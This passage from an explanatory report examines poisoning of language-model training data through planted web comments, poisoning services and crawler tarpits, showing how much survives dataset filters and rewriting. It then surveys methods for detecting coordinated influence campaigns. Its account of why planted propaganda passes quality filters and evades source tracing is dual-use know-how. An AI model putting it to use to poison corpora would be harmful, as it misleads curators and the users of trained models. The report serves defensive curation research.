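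| Planted share of tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, a hundredth of the highest dose produced more than half of the shift. After tuning, the effect was small and did not grow steadily with the dose, so it may be mostly noise. The tuned model showed no shift towards the promoted brand, even at the highest dose, when the planted passages had no question and answer labels and so looked more like ordinary comments.

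These doses are shares of tokens, so the 0.1% in the table isn't comparable with HalfLife's 0.13% of pages. At about 50 tokens each, eighty million 37-word comments would total four billion tokens, or roughly 0.04% of the Olmo 3 pool. That share is between the two higher doses, but reaching it would take a comment on practically every available page. A campaign that reached one in a hundred of those pages would fall below the lowest dose in the experiment.

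Graf and colleagues use the 250-document result to estimate how many pages an attacker would need to try to plant a hidden trigger. The comparison is loose because those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, and nobody has shown that the same number of short comments would work.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues also tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini rephrase several hundred pages containing planted text. Rewriting defends reasonably well against strange strings but poorly against opinions. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents and a trigger word in 6.7%, while claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

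### Poisoning services and crawler traps

Zhang and colleagues studied tools that generate whole documents, many of them deliberately wrong, whereas a planted comment is a small part of somebody else's page. The tools were Poison Fountain, a service that supplies website owners with faulty text and code to serve to AI crawlers, and two tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine.

To find out whether crawlers had stored any of this output, the researchers checked eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Common Crawl had captured output from three of them between January and June 2026, in 704 captures that contained 564 distinct documents. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 14 from Poison Fountain and the rest from a blogger's home-made tarpit. The tools' developers ran all three sites. Common Crawl had no output from the other five addresses, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers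 and in another because its text loaded only in a browser.

The Nepenthes page in FineWeb turned up in a search of more than 443 million of the dataset's documents, drawn from two crawls. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from the Nepenthes site in those crawls. When Zhang and colleagues ran archived pages from the site through their own copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3% survived, so they would have expected about one of the 36 to appear in FineWeb. The match is useful evidence that such reconstructions can predict what a released dataset contains, although it rests on a single page.

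Poison Fountain provides the clearest test of whether filters detect errors. Three researchers read 322 of its documents and looked for false claims, broken logic and references to software functions that don't exist or don't work as described. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents.

The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the documents it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. Nearly all of the code was valid in form, which is what the pipeline checks. This result would matter in practice only if somebody uploaded the code to public repositories, because StarCoder2's training data comes from there and not from web pages.

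Results for text varied much more. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines of FineWeb and of C4 and DCLM, two other public datasets built from Common Crawl, and measured how much of each kind of text survived:

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
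| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

DCLM let through only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but it removes nearly everything, including real documentation and 98.8% of a sample from FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary crawled pages, but only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English, so many were removed because of their language. Real documentation is a better comparison because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. C4 kept almost the same share of each, while FineWeb kept more of the fake documentation than of the real. Most of the fake documents that the pipelines removed failed a single formatting rule.

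The trained quality classifiers did no better. DCLM's classifier alone passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Zhang and colleagues also compared poisoned examples from three published attacks with clean versions of the same documents. Survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often.

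These filters select pages by their form, so they remove tarpit output that doesn't look like an article but keep false statements in text that does. A propaganda article in competent English should therefore survive about as often as an honest article of the same length and layout. No one has tested this with a known campaign, but a curator with a list of a campaign's pages could do so with public tools.

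A different kind of filter would check whether each document is true, but this would be difficult to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the definition of a defect that the human readers had used. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human readers agreed with one another at 0.92. Stronger models may do better, but checking for truth can only catch propaganda that contains a false statement.

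### Why the source of a comment gives little away

Planted comments get past any method that judges sites by their owners. Someone might post the same claim on a gardening blog, a local newspaper and a travel diary, and the sites' only connection would be that the same person or program posted on them. Blocking the sites would penalise their owners for someone else's comments and remove their articles from the training data.

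The commenter is no easier to trace, because a crawl has no account records. It usually contains a display name and perhaps a date, but nothing to show whether the same name on the gardening blog and the travel diary belongs to the same person. A campaign can also use a new name each time.

Extraction then removes the boundary between the article and the comment. In the finished corpus they may form one document at one address, so that the planted claim appears to come from the gardening blog. The remaining evidence is in the wording of the comments, which is hard to compare across sites once the comments have merged with the surrounding text.

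### Handling comments separately

Graf and colleagues propose that extractors either strip out comments or apply separate filters to them. Existing software partly supports this. According to its guide *With Python*, the extractor Trafilatura includes comments by default but can leave them out or return them separately from the main text. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists an option for whether to treat comment sections as main content.

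A switch works only if the program can recognise a comment section. With the method in *No comments* (2021), the user inspects a site's HTML, finds the code that surrounds the comments, and writes it into a file. The program can then cut out the whole section or isolate each comment with its metadata. Doing this by hand for millions of domains isn't feasible. But Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85% of the pages with commenting software, so rules for a few common systems might cover much of the web.

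Deleting all comments would remove useful text if the extractor also mistook forums for comment sections. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages by format and found that language models had low confidence when classifying a page as a comment section or a discussion forum, so they merged the two categories. When they searched for the mix of pages that would most improve a model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the best mix contained extra question-and-answer forums. Current extractor design also favours keeping this text. Under the grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026), for example, user comments count as main content on forums and question-and-answer pages.

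Filtering the comments separately would avoid this loss. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) show that filtering parts of a page is practical. They had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents, then trained a small classifier to do the same for 15 million. The model labelled 14% of the lines low quality, including 2.2% that were promotion or spam, although FineWeb's filters had already accepted all of those documents. Small models trained on the cleaned text reached the same benchmark scores with up to 25% less data.

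Henriksson and colleagues' classifier would probably not catch a well-written planted comment, because they count natural, continuous prose as high quality and give forum posts as an example. The greater benefit of separating comments is that a curator can store each one with its page address, displayed name and date, and later search for the same claim or wording under hundreds of unrelated articles.

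### Marking where text came from

Graf and colleagues also propose flagging pages on which anyone can post without an account, or giving them less weight in training. The curator would have to do this from the HTML, because text extraction removes the comment form. The flag would cover 23% of the pages with commenting software, and most of those have presumably never hosted a campaign. It would also miss campaigns that register accounts. The flag is a weak reason to delete a page, but it could help decide which comments to examine first, especially if it applied only to the comments and not to the article.

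Zhang and colleagues suggest using public disclosures, since Reddit posts had disclosed all three sites whose output they traced to Common Crawl. Common Crawl also held 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no post in their collection had disclosed. A list built from those posts would therefore have missed 88.5% of all the output they found. These developers also advertise their tools openly, which the operators of a covert campaign have every reason to avoid.

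### Comparing one crawl with the next

Finally, Graf and colleagues propose that curators compare successive captures of a page and treat user-submitted text that appears between them as higher risk. Common Crawl should have at least one earlier capture for about 77% of the pages in its June 2026 release, since 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages had addresses new to the archive. Some of those earlier captures may be years old.

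Comparing whole pages would be nearly useless. Common Crawl measures the overlap between its monthly crawls using fingerprints of each page's content, and the overlap it finds is similar in size to the method's 1% error rate. This is partly because each crawl visits different pages, but a new advertisement code or a changed date is also enough to alter a fingerprint. The comparison would have to cover only the comments, which requires separating them from the rest of the page first.

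Even then, new comments are normal. A rule that flagged them all would flag ordinary lively discussions, and would miss any comment posted before the first crawl. The pattern across pages could be more informative. If old articles on many unrelated sites all gained comments on the same subject between two crawls, after years without any, that would be hard to explain by chance.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect Wikipedia snapshots from malicious edits. The first was to visit articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't predict when to make an edit. The second was to hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. The researchers expected both to make an attack harder without preventing it, because an attacker could choose neglected articles or languages with few moderators, where volunteers take longer to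 make corrections.

A curator could apply the waiting period to comments by keeping only those still present in a later crawl. This would exclude comments deleted in the meantime by site owners who moderate, but it would also leave out recent discussion. It would not help with abandoned blogs, where a planted comment can stay up as long as the site exists.

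## Finding accounts that act together

Social media companies and academic researchers look for coordinated campaigns by comparing accounts. The academic methods are easier for a curator to use because they rely mostly on public behaviour. But nearly all tests of these methods used Twitter (now X) accounts, so their accuracy on websites is unknown.

### What platforms use and what they publish

A platform's investigators combine private records, such as which accounts share a phone or network address, with the accounts' behaviour and outside tips. In its takedown announcements, Meta usually reports how many accounts and pages it removed, where the operators worked and whom they targeted. It sometimes credits a tip from journalists, researchers or law enforcement. It seldom explains in detail how it connected the accounts, since other operators could use the explanation to avoid being caught.

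*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) outlines a Google defence system in use at "a major Online Video Platform". One part uses "account relatedness" to look for networks of accounts. Another recognises patterns typical of machine-made spam, and language models adapted to the task interpret new trends in that spam. Over six months, the system led to the termination of 50,000 clusters comprising 130,000 channels, and the automation halved the number of human reviews.

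That is an average of only 2.6 channels per cluster. Two or three channels leave few public traces of working together, so the platform's private records probably matter a great deal, and an outsider could not expect to match the result. The system also targeted mass-produced spam, which may have no political purpose. A count of terminations doesn't show how many were mistakes or how many networks the system missed.

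Twitter used to publish far more than this. After suspending accounts for taking part in an influence operation, it released archives of everything they had posted, but it no longer offers these archives. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, analysed archives from 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. The archives ranged widely in size. One held 3,841 accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency, while a later one linked to the same agency held 16 accounts used to try to bring pro-Russian views into politics in the Central African Republic.

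Testing a detector requires ordinary accounts as well as coordinated ones, to measure how often it flags accounts wrongly. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs 26 campaigns with ordinary accounts that posted on related topics at similar times. Most of the recent accuracy figures come from these 26 datasets.

### From shared links to a network

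The standard academic method builds a co-action network, a graph that links accounts when they do the same thing. Two accounts can be linked even if they have never followed or mentioned each other. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general procedure, and *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different final stage. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) combines the two approaches to study the 2024 American election.

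The researcher first chooses an action. Cinus and colleagues chose link sharing because a web address is the same on Facebook, Telegram and X. Posts on these platforms differ too much in length and style to compare their wording. They expanded shortened links and dropped accounts that had shared fewer than ten different links. They also dropped the most common links and those that occurred fewer than five times.

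A poor choice of action can make the rest of the procedure useless. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) tested several actions on 1.35 million videos about the same election. They found suspicious groups by looking for synchronised posting, repeated speech and reused footage. Looking for accounts that replied to comments with videos, or combined their own videos with somebody else's, didn't reveal such groups because ordinary TikTok users do both all the time.

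The next step is a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, showing how often each account shared each link. The researcher then gives rare links more weight. If two accounts both share the day's biggest news story, this says little about them, but if both share an obscure page that hardly anyone else has noticed, it says more. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use this formula:

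weight of a link = ln(1 + N / n)

N is the number of accounts in the table and n is the number that shared the link. Multiplying each count in an account's row by the link's weight gives a list of numbers, or vector, for that account. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, the same 0-to-1 measure that Waight and colleagues used to compare documents.

Suppose that four accounts share five links between them:

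| Account | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three accounts shared link 1 and three shared link 2, so each of these links has a weight of ln(1 + 4/3), or 0.85. Links 3 and 4 have two sharers each and a weight of ln(1 + 4/2), or 1.10. Only C shared link 5, which has a weight of ln(1 + 4/1), or 1.61.

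To compare A and B, multiply their weighted entries link by link and add the results. Only links 3 and 4 contribute, and the sum is 1.10² + 1.10², or about 2.4. Then divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Each vector has a length of √(0.85² + 1.10² + 1.10²), so the product is about 3.1 and the similarity is 0.77. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Pair | Links in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
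|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| C and D | 2 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| A and D, B and D | 1 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| A and C, B and C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Without weighting, C and D look most alike, followed by A and B. Weighting reverses this order because the links A and B have in common are rarer, and because D never shared C's most heavily weighted link.

### Pruning the network and extracting groups

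In this small example, every account has at least one link in common with every other. Real networks are often nearly as densely connected, so the researcher has to remove weak connections before any groups become visible.

Pacheco and colleagues did this by pruning edges, keeping only the pairs whose similarity exceeds a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.7 leaves A and B as the only suspicious pair. At 0.5, C and D form a second pair. At 0.3, D's connections to A and B also remain, and all four accounts merge into one group. The data don't show which cut-off is right. Published cut-offs are often very strict. Cinus and colleagues, for instance, required a similarity of 0.95 when they compared the wording of posts.

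The 2024 method of Luceri, Pantè and colleagues instead removes accounts on the edge of the network and keeps the central ones. It uses eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for an account connected to many other accounts with high scores. The reasoning is that members of a campaign resemble many other members, while an ordinary user may resemble one or two people by accident. But the method counts every connection equally, however weak. In the example, all four accounts would get the same score because each is connected to the other three. Pote and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. When they merged the networks for several kinds of action, every campaign had at least 60% of all possible connections, and centrality was of little use.

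Cinus and colleagues pruned edges and accounts together. They tried many combinations of the two cut-offs and measured the density of each remaining group, meaning the share of possible connections within it that exist. They then looked for the cut-offs at which even the least dense group became much denser. This procedure needs no examples of known campaigns. It found groups of accounts promoting Russian-affiliated media on both Telegram and X in posts from May and June 2024. The researchers had no labels to check these groups against, so the study shows suspicious behaviour but doesn't measure the method's accuracy.

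Finally, the researcher identifies the groups. The simplest rule treats any set of accounts that remain connected as one group. Other methods use community detection, a family of algorithms that divide a network into parts with many connections inside them and few between them. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) warns that the most common kind assigns every account to some group, including genuine accounts that are alike only by chance. A dense group is therefore not proof of a campaign, and *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) reports that density alone does not indicate how well a method detects one.

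### Adding time

Two accounts that share a link within ten seconds are more suspicious than two that share it a month apart. The simplest way to include time is to treat it as another item in the table. Each column stands for a period, such as five or thirty minutes, and an account gets an entry if it posted during that period. This finds accounts that post in the same periods, even if their content differs.

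A stricter approach divides the campaign into time windows and connects two accounts only if they took the same action, such as reposting the same post, within one window. Earlier studies had used windows ranging from one second to several weeks, usually without testing other lengths. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) compared seven lengths, from ten seconds to one day, on 14 Twitter campaigns. For each length, they built the networks, applied community detection and checked the resulting groups against Twitter's labels.

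When short windows produced any groups, those groups consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts. In two campaigns, one run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and one from Ghana and Nigeria, more than 80% of the short windows contained a group made up mostly of campaign accounts. In the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, almost none did, because the accounts acted too slowly or too rarely. Longer windows recovered more of these campaigns but also drew in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular material. They also produced many more groups to examine. For one Chinese campaign, the average number of groups rose from about 3 with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows.

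The precision figures for short windows are higher than they would be in practice, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated them only for windows in which they had found a group made up mostly of campaign accounts. An investigator without labels would also have to deal with all the other groups.

They also tested overlapping windows. If one account reposts something at 11:59 and another at 12:01, a boundary at noon separates them, and overlapping windows should fix this. The overlap made almost no difference, perhaps partly because they merged each window with the next before looking for groups, which already fixes most of these separations.

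Ranking groups by how intensely they cooperate can be misleading. In the campaign from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, the largest group in the one-minute windows consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts, yet its members rarely reposted more than one item in common within the same minute. A rule based only on frequent repetition would have ranked this group low.

Iannucci and colleagues avoid fixed windows by letting the evidence fade gradually. Each time two accounts perform the same action, the connection between them gains

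e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that performed the action at all, and β sets how fast the evidence fades. If β is 0.1 per minute, two accounts that share a link at the same moment add the full amount, a gap of ten minutes reduces it to 37%, and a gap of an hour reduces it to almost nothing. Dividing by n − 1 has the same purpose as weighting rare links. When only two accounts share a link, the pair gets full credit, but when 101 accounts share it, each pair gets a hundredth. The researchers choose β separately for each kind of action, taking the value that divides the network most clearly into groups, so they need no labels to set it.

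Web crawls lack most of this precision in time, because a publication date often gives only the day. A curator would therefore have to use windows of a day or longer, and Panayiotou and colleagues found that campaign accounts mixed most with ordinary ones in windows of that length.

### Combining several kinds of action

Some campaigns repost the same messages, some push the same hashtags, and others write original posts that mention the same people. A detector that checks for only one of these behaviours will miss campaigns that rely on another. Two accounts may also be moderately similar in several respects, none of which would be suspicious alone.

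Researchers usually build a separate network for each kind of action and then combine them. The simplest method connects two accounts if they are connected in any of the networks. Iannucci and colleagues object that a campaign can easily exploit this by liking or following many random accounts to hide its real pattern. They instead keep each kind of action in its own layer and look for groups of accounts that stay connected across the layers.

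Pote and colleagues also used an unusual kind of evidence, the software used for posting. Twitter recorded the name of the app behind each post, such as its own iPhone app, a commercial scheduling service or a program the operators had written themselves. In one case, twelve accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency were posting through five obscure apps, and activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts only reposted, mixing items from real outlets such as the Guardian and Time with items from invented local news accounts.

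To measure how much the app names helped, the researchers started with five established signals: hashtags, links, reposted messages, reposted accounts and posting times. They used a network of accounts for each signal and kept only connections too strong to be likely by chance. They then scored each account by the largest number of networks connecting it to any one other account. For example, an account that shares unusual hashtags, links and posting times with the same other account scores three.

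They report the result as AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across the 26 campaigns, adding the app names raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64, and the score improved in every campaign except the Cuban one. Even with five signals combined, the detector did only slightly better than chance in the median campaign.

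Shared software can also make separate groups look connected. Pote and colleagues found a group of Turkish apps and a group of Russian apps that appeared connected only because some accounts in both also used Hootsuite, a popular tool for managing social media. They found a similar link between Russian and Venezuelan accounts that had used the same commercial service to post news automatically. Unrelated websites can likewise look connected because they use the same popular hosting company or publishing software.

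Outside researchers can no longer use this signal on X, because the company has removed the app names from the data it provides.

### How accurate the methods are

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), Vargas, Emami and Traynor built a co-action network for each day of activity on Twitter and trained a classifier to tell the networks of influence campaigns from those of legitimate communities. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of true items that the detector flags). F1 was 0.98 on later activity from campaigns that the classifier had already seen, but it fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns, mainly because of false alarms.

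The second figure matters more to a curator, who is looking for networks that nobody has identified yet. But it comes from an easier task than the curator's. The classifier judged a whole community's activity on a given day, so somebody had already decided which accounts belonged together.

Later work has concentrated on methods that need no training examples. In *Unsupervised Detection of Coordinated Information Operations in the Wild* (2025), Smith, Ehrett and Warren used Bayesian inference to estimate which grouping of accounts best explains the data. Their model assumes that members of a group have similar characteristics and promote similar narratives. On five Twitter operations from three countries, it did better than models using either kind of evidence alone and almost as well as a method trained on labelled accounts. Five operations are too few to show how well it would work in general.

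Iannucci and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing 20 methods, five of them their own, on all 26 labelled campaigns. The highest median F1 works out at 0.39. It belongs to a simple older method that connects accounts if they use the same hashtag within five minutes. The medians for this and three other methods show how differently they fail:

| What the method compares | Precision | Recall | F1 |
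|---|---|---|---|
| Same hashtag within five minutes | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Similar wording in nearby posts | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Same link, with evidence fading over time | 0.21 | 0.00 | below 0.01 |
| Hashtags, reposts, mentions and links in separate layers | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the F1 in a row doesn't follow exactly from the precision and recall beside it.)

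The text method found about two thirds of a typical campaign, but nine in ten of the accounts it flagged were innocent. The layered method's best group in a typical campaign contained no innocent accounts, but only about a tenth of the campaign's accounts. Iannucci and colleagues recommend the layered method because it came first on a measure that rewards large, pure groups and doesn't penalise a method for the accounts it misses. That measure makes sense for an analyst who wants a reliable place to start an investigation, but removing a whole campaign from a corpus would require much higher recall.

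Even 0.39 overstates real-world performance, because when a method produced many groups, the researchers scored the one that best matched the labels. An investigator without labels can't know which group that is. Results also varied widely between campaigns. The hashtag method scored 0.82 on one Russian campaign and 0.08 on another. Some of this variation is noise, because a few campaigns were very small. After Pote and colleagues cleaned the data, one had four campaign accounts left and another had nine.

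The three link-based methods in the comparison performed worst, never scoring above 0.22 on any campaign, probably because these Twitter campaigns seldom had many accounts posting the same link. This is a problem for curators because links are among the best-preserved evidence in a web crawl. Networks of websites may well behave differently, since much of their activity is linking and republishing, but the Twitter results don't justify assuming that link sharing will be enough to detect them.

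Some of the higher figures in this field depend on which accounts the researchers leave out. Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by combining evidence from reposts, hashtags and links, and reached a mean AUC of about 0.75 on nine campaigns. They first excluded accounts with too little activity to compare. This removed about half of the 9,822 campaign accounts (two thirds, excluding the largest campaign) and more than 96% of the ordinary accounts. As a result, campaign accounts rose from about 6% of the data to about half.

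In use, a detector would face a much less balanced mixture than this. One of the Russian datasets that Pote and colleagues used contains 20 campaign accounts and 25,550 ordinary ones. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag more than 250 ordinary accounts, or about thirteen for every campaign account. Coordinated sites are probably rare among the millions of domains in a crawl, so a curator should expect at least as many false flags for each correct one.

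### Where the labels come from

All of these figures rely on Twitter's decisions being correct. An account counts as part of a campaign if Twitter suspended it as part of one, and as ordinary if it comes from the comparison group. The labels are therefore biased towards the kinds of campaign Twitter could already catch.

This can make detectors look better than they are. If Twitter's investigators noticed a network because its accounts posted in unison, a method that looks for posting in unison will do well on that network. Campaigns that avoided posting in unison may never have entered the archives, and tests on the archives cannot show how many of them a method would miss. Recall in these studies is the share of the accounts Twitter caught that the method also catches.

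The labels can also make a detector look worse. If it correctly identifies a campaign account that Twitter overlooked, the test counts this as a false alarm. This may happen often, since Luceri and colleagues found that TikTok had suspended or removed only a small fraction of the accounts they considered suspicious. Some of the others may have been innocent, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

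Silva and colleagues point out that the labels also don't identify which accounts worked directly with one another. Two accounts in the same archive may have belonged to separate teams that never pushed the same message. A method that puts them in different groups may describe the operation correctly but still score lower on a measure such as Iannucci and colleagues' F1, which counts only the best-matching group.

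Finally, the archives are old and come from one platform. The takedowns that Pote and colleagues studied ended in 2021, before operators could hand most of the writing to language models. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) notes that each archive records one operation over one period, while operators change their behaviour to escape detection. Iannucci and colleagues add that researchers have studied reposts far more than shared links, partly because of the data available. No comparable public collection of labelled campaigns and matched ordinary sites exists for websites, so a curator would have to assemble one before measuring anything.

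## Testing whether a cluster is more than chance

Every clustering procedure finds clusters even in random data, according to *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*. A dense group of accounts therefore doesn't prove there is a campaign, and an investigator also needs to know how easily such a group could arise by chance.

Researchers often judge a division of a network into groups by its modularity, which is high when the groups have more connections inside them than random wiring would give on average. But *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed that random graphs can have high modularity too. An algorithm can choose among a vast number of divisions, and some will fit chance patterns in any particular network. High modularity therefore doesn't show that anybody worked together, though it can help researchers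 choose settings, as it did for Iannucci and colleagues when they decided how fast evidence should fade with time.

### What independent accounts would do

Comparing suspects with ordinary accounts can reverse a finding. Wang and colleagues had reported that the influence operations of thirteen states interacted with one another deliberately. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern but added ordinary accounts that had posted on similar topics at the same time. In the raw data, the operation run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed to have ties to the Qatari one through reposts and replies, but the comparison gave p-values of 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance is at work, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. No pair of states showed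 a significant tie in any of 197 tests. This doesn't prove that the states worked separately, because some of the groups were small, such as the Qatari one, which had only 29 accounts.

If no matched sample of ordinary accounts exists, a researcher can use a null model, a statistical description of how much similarity independent actors would show by chance. Silva and colleagues build theirs by listing every time an account used an item, such as a hashtag, and then randomly reassigning the items among the accounts. Each account keeps its level of activity and each item keeps its popularity, but the shuffle removes any deliberate connection between accounts. Full shuffles would take too long, so the researchers approximate them with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. A pair's p-value is in effect the share of draws that show at least as much similarity as the real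 pair.

In the Cuban campaign's data, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random draws were that similar for the less active pair, compared with more than 90% for the busier pair. The median similarity expected by chance is about 0.2 for two accounts that each used hashtags ten times, and above 0.9 for two that each used them 500 times. A fixed cut-off doesn't account for this effect of activity. Large websites probably pose the same problem, since two busy news sites will link to many of the same pages without coordinating.

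Silva and colleagues combine the evidence from reposts, hashtags and links by multiplying the p-values for each pair of accounts. The product is useful only for ranking, because the signals aren't independent and the researchers don't correct for the number of pairs they test. A product of 0.001 therefore doesn't mean that the similarity had a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance. The rankings were nearly perfect for one Venezuelan campaign, but for one Iranian campaign six of the eight versions of the method did worse than random guessing.

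### Turning timing into a score

A ranking always has a top entry, even when the data contain no campaign. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (October 2026), Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä worked out how large and how closely synchronised a group must be before any test could reliably detect it.

Their test looks at timing. Suppose accounts A and B have both used the same hashtag. For each time A used it, the researchers measure how long it took until B next used it. They do the same from B to A and average all the intervals. Then they replace the real times with random ones, repeat this 100 times, and count how many of the random versions have an average interval as short as the real one or shorter. If r of them do, the p-value is

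p = (r + 1) / 101

This avoids having to choose a time window, a choice that Panayiotou and colleagues found decides which campaigns are visible. If A and B share several hashtags, the researchers merge the p-values into one with Fisher's method, a standard formula for combining independent tests. They treat each kind of action as a separate layer, such as hashtags, links or reposts, and convert each pair's p-value in a layer into a score:

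score = −ln p − 1

A p-value of 1 gives a score of −1, a p-value of 0.37 gives about 0, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 3.6. The scores of independent pairs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A single shared item can contribute at most 3.62, because p can't be lower than 1/101. The researchers cap every score at 20, which a pair can reach only by sharing at least nine items. They had not checked their null models for more extreme values, and without a cap a few pairs with such values could dominate the results.

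### Four definitions of chance

The p-value depends on how the random times are drawn. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä compared four null models, all of which randomise only the times at which accounts used items and preserve which items each account used and how often.

| Null model | Where the random times come from | What it attributes to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | An even spread over the whole period in which anyone took that kind of action | Only the length of the period |
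| Uniform-account | An even spread over each account's own active period | When each account started and stopped posting |
| Account-activity | The real date, with an hour typical of that account on that day of the week | Dates and daily routines |
| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts acted on the same item | Bursts of interest in an item |

Two strangers in Madrid who usually go online at nine in the morning might both share a breaking story at 9:05. The match looks suspicious under either uniform model. The account-activity model accounts for their shared routine, but not for the story breaking at nine. The item-virality model accounts for the breaking story, provided that many other people shared it at about the same time. None of the four models accounts for both routines and bursts of interest.

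The item-virality model also works poorly on rare items. If only two accounts shared a link, once each, the model can draw random times only from those two. The random versions are then always at least as close together as the real actions, so the p-value is 1 however suspicious the timing was. Most other methods, by contrast, give the most weight to links that hardly anyone else has shared.

The account-activity model also has a weakness for websites, because it keeps the date and redraws the hour, and a crawled page often gives only a date. That would leave nothing to test. A curator might do better with p-values for unusual overlap in content, such as those of Silva and colleagues, which don't involve timing. The rest of the theory would still apply, since it requires only that p-values be valid for independent pairs.

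### When a group is large enough to find

The scores can be arranged in a square table with a row and a column for each of n accounts. A coordinated group of k accounts produces raised scores wherever its members' rows and columns meet. Mathematicians call detecting such a group the planted submatrix problem. The group's signal strength, μ, is the average score among its pairs, and the question is how high μ must be for a test to detect the group.

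The simplest test adds up all the scores. The group adds μ for each of its k(k − 1)/2 pairs, while chance moves the total up or down by about √(n(n − 1)/2). These two amounts are equal when

μ(sum) = √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The spectral test instead calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when a set of accounts have high scores with one another. In a large table of pure chance it is close to 2√n. A group begins to push it higher when μ(k − 1) exceeds √n, so the boundary is

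μ(spectral) = √n / (k − 1)

A computer can run both tests quickly, so the lower of the two values is the practical boundary. Checking every possible group of k accounts could reveal weaker signals, but the number of ways to choose 150 accounts from 10,000 has more than 300 digits.

There is also a limit that no method can overcome, however much computing time it has. This is the information-theoretic boundary, which is approximately

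μ(information) = min{ √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), √2 · n/k² }

Below it, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing a real group add up to at least 0.34 for every possible test. Tossing a coin would give a total of 1, so "impossible" here means that no test is reliable, though one may still do better than chance. The 0.34 is a convention, and choosing a different value would change only the second expression in the formula.

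Detection is impossible if μ is below the information-theoretic boundary, easy if μ reaches the practical boundary, and hard in between. For groups smaller than √n, "hard" means that the sum and spectral tests both fail, but nobody has proved that every other fast test would fail too.

In the easy regime, a test can detect that the table contains a group, but a curator also needs to identify its members. That is at least as difficult, and the sum test can't do it because it produces a single number for the whole table.

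### Combining signals

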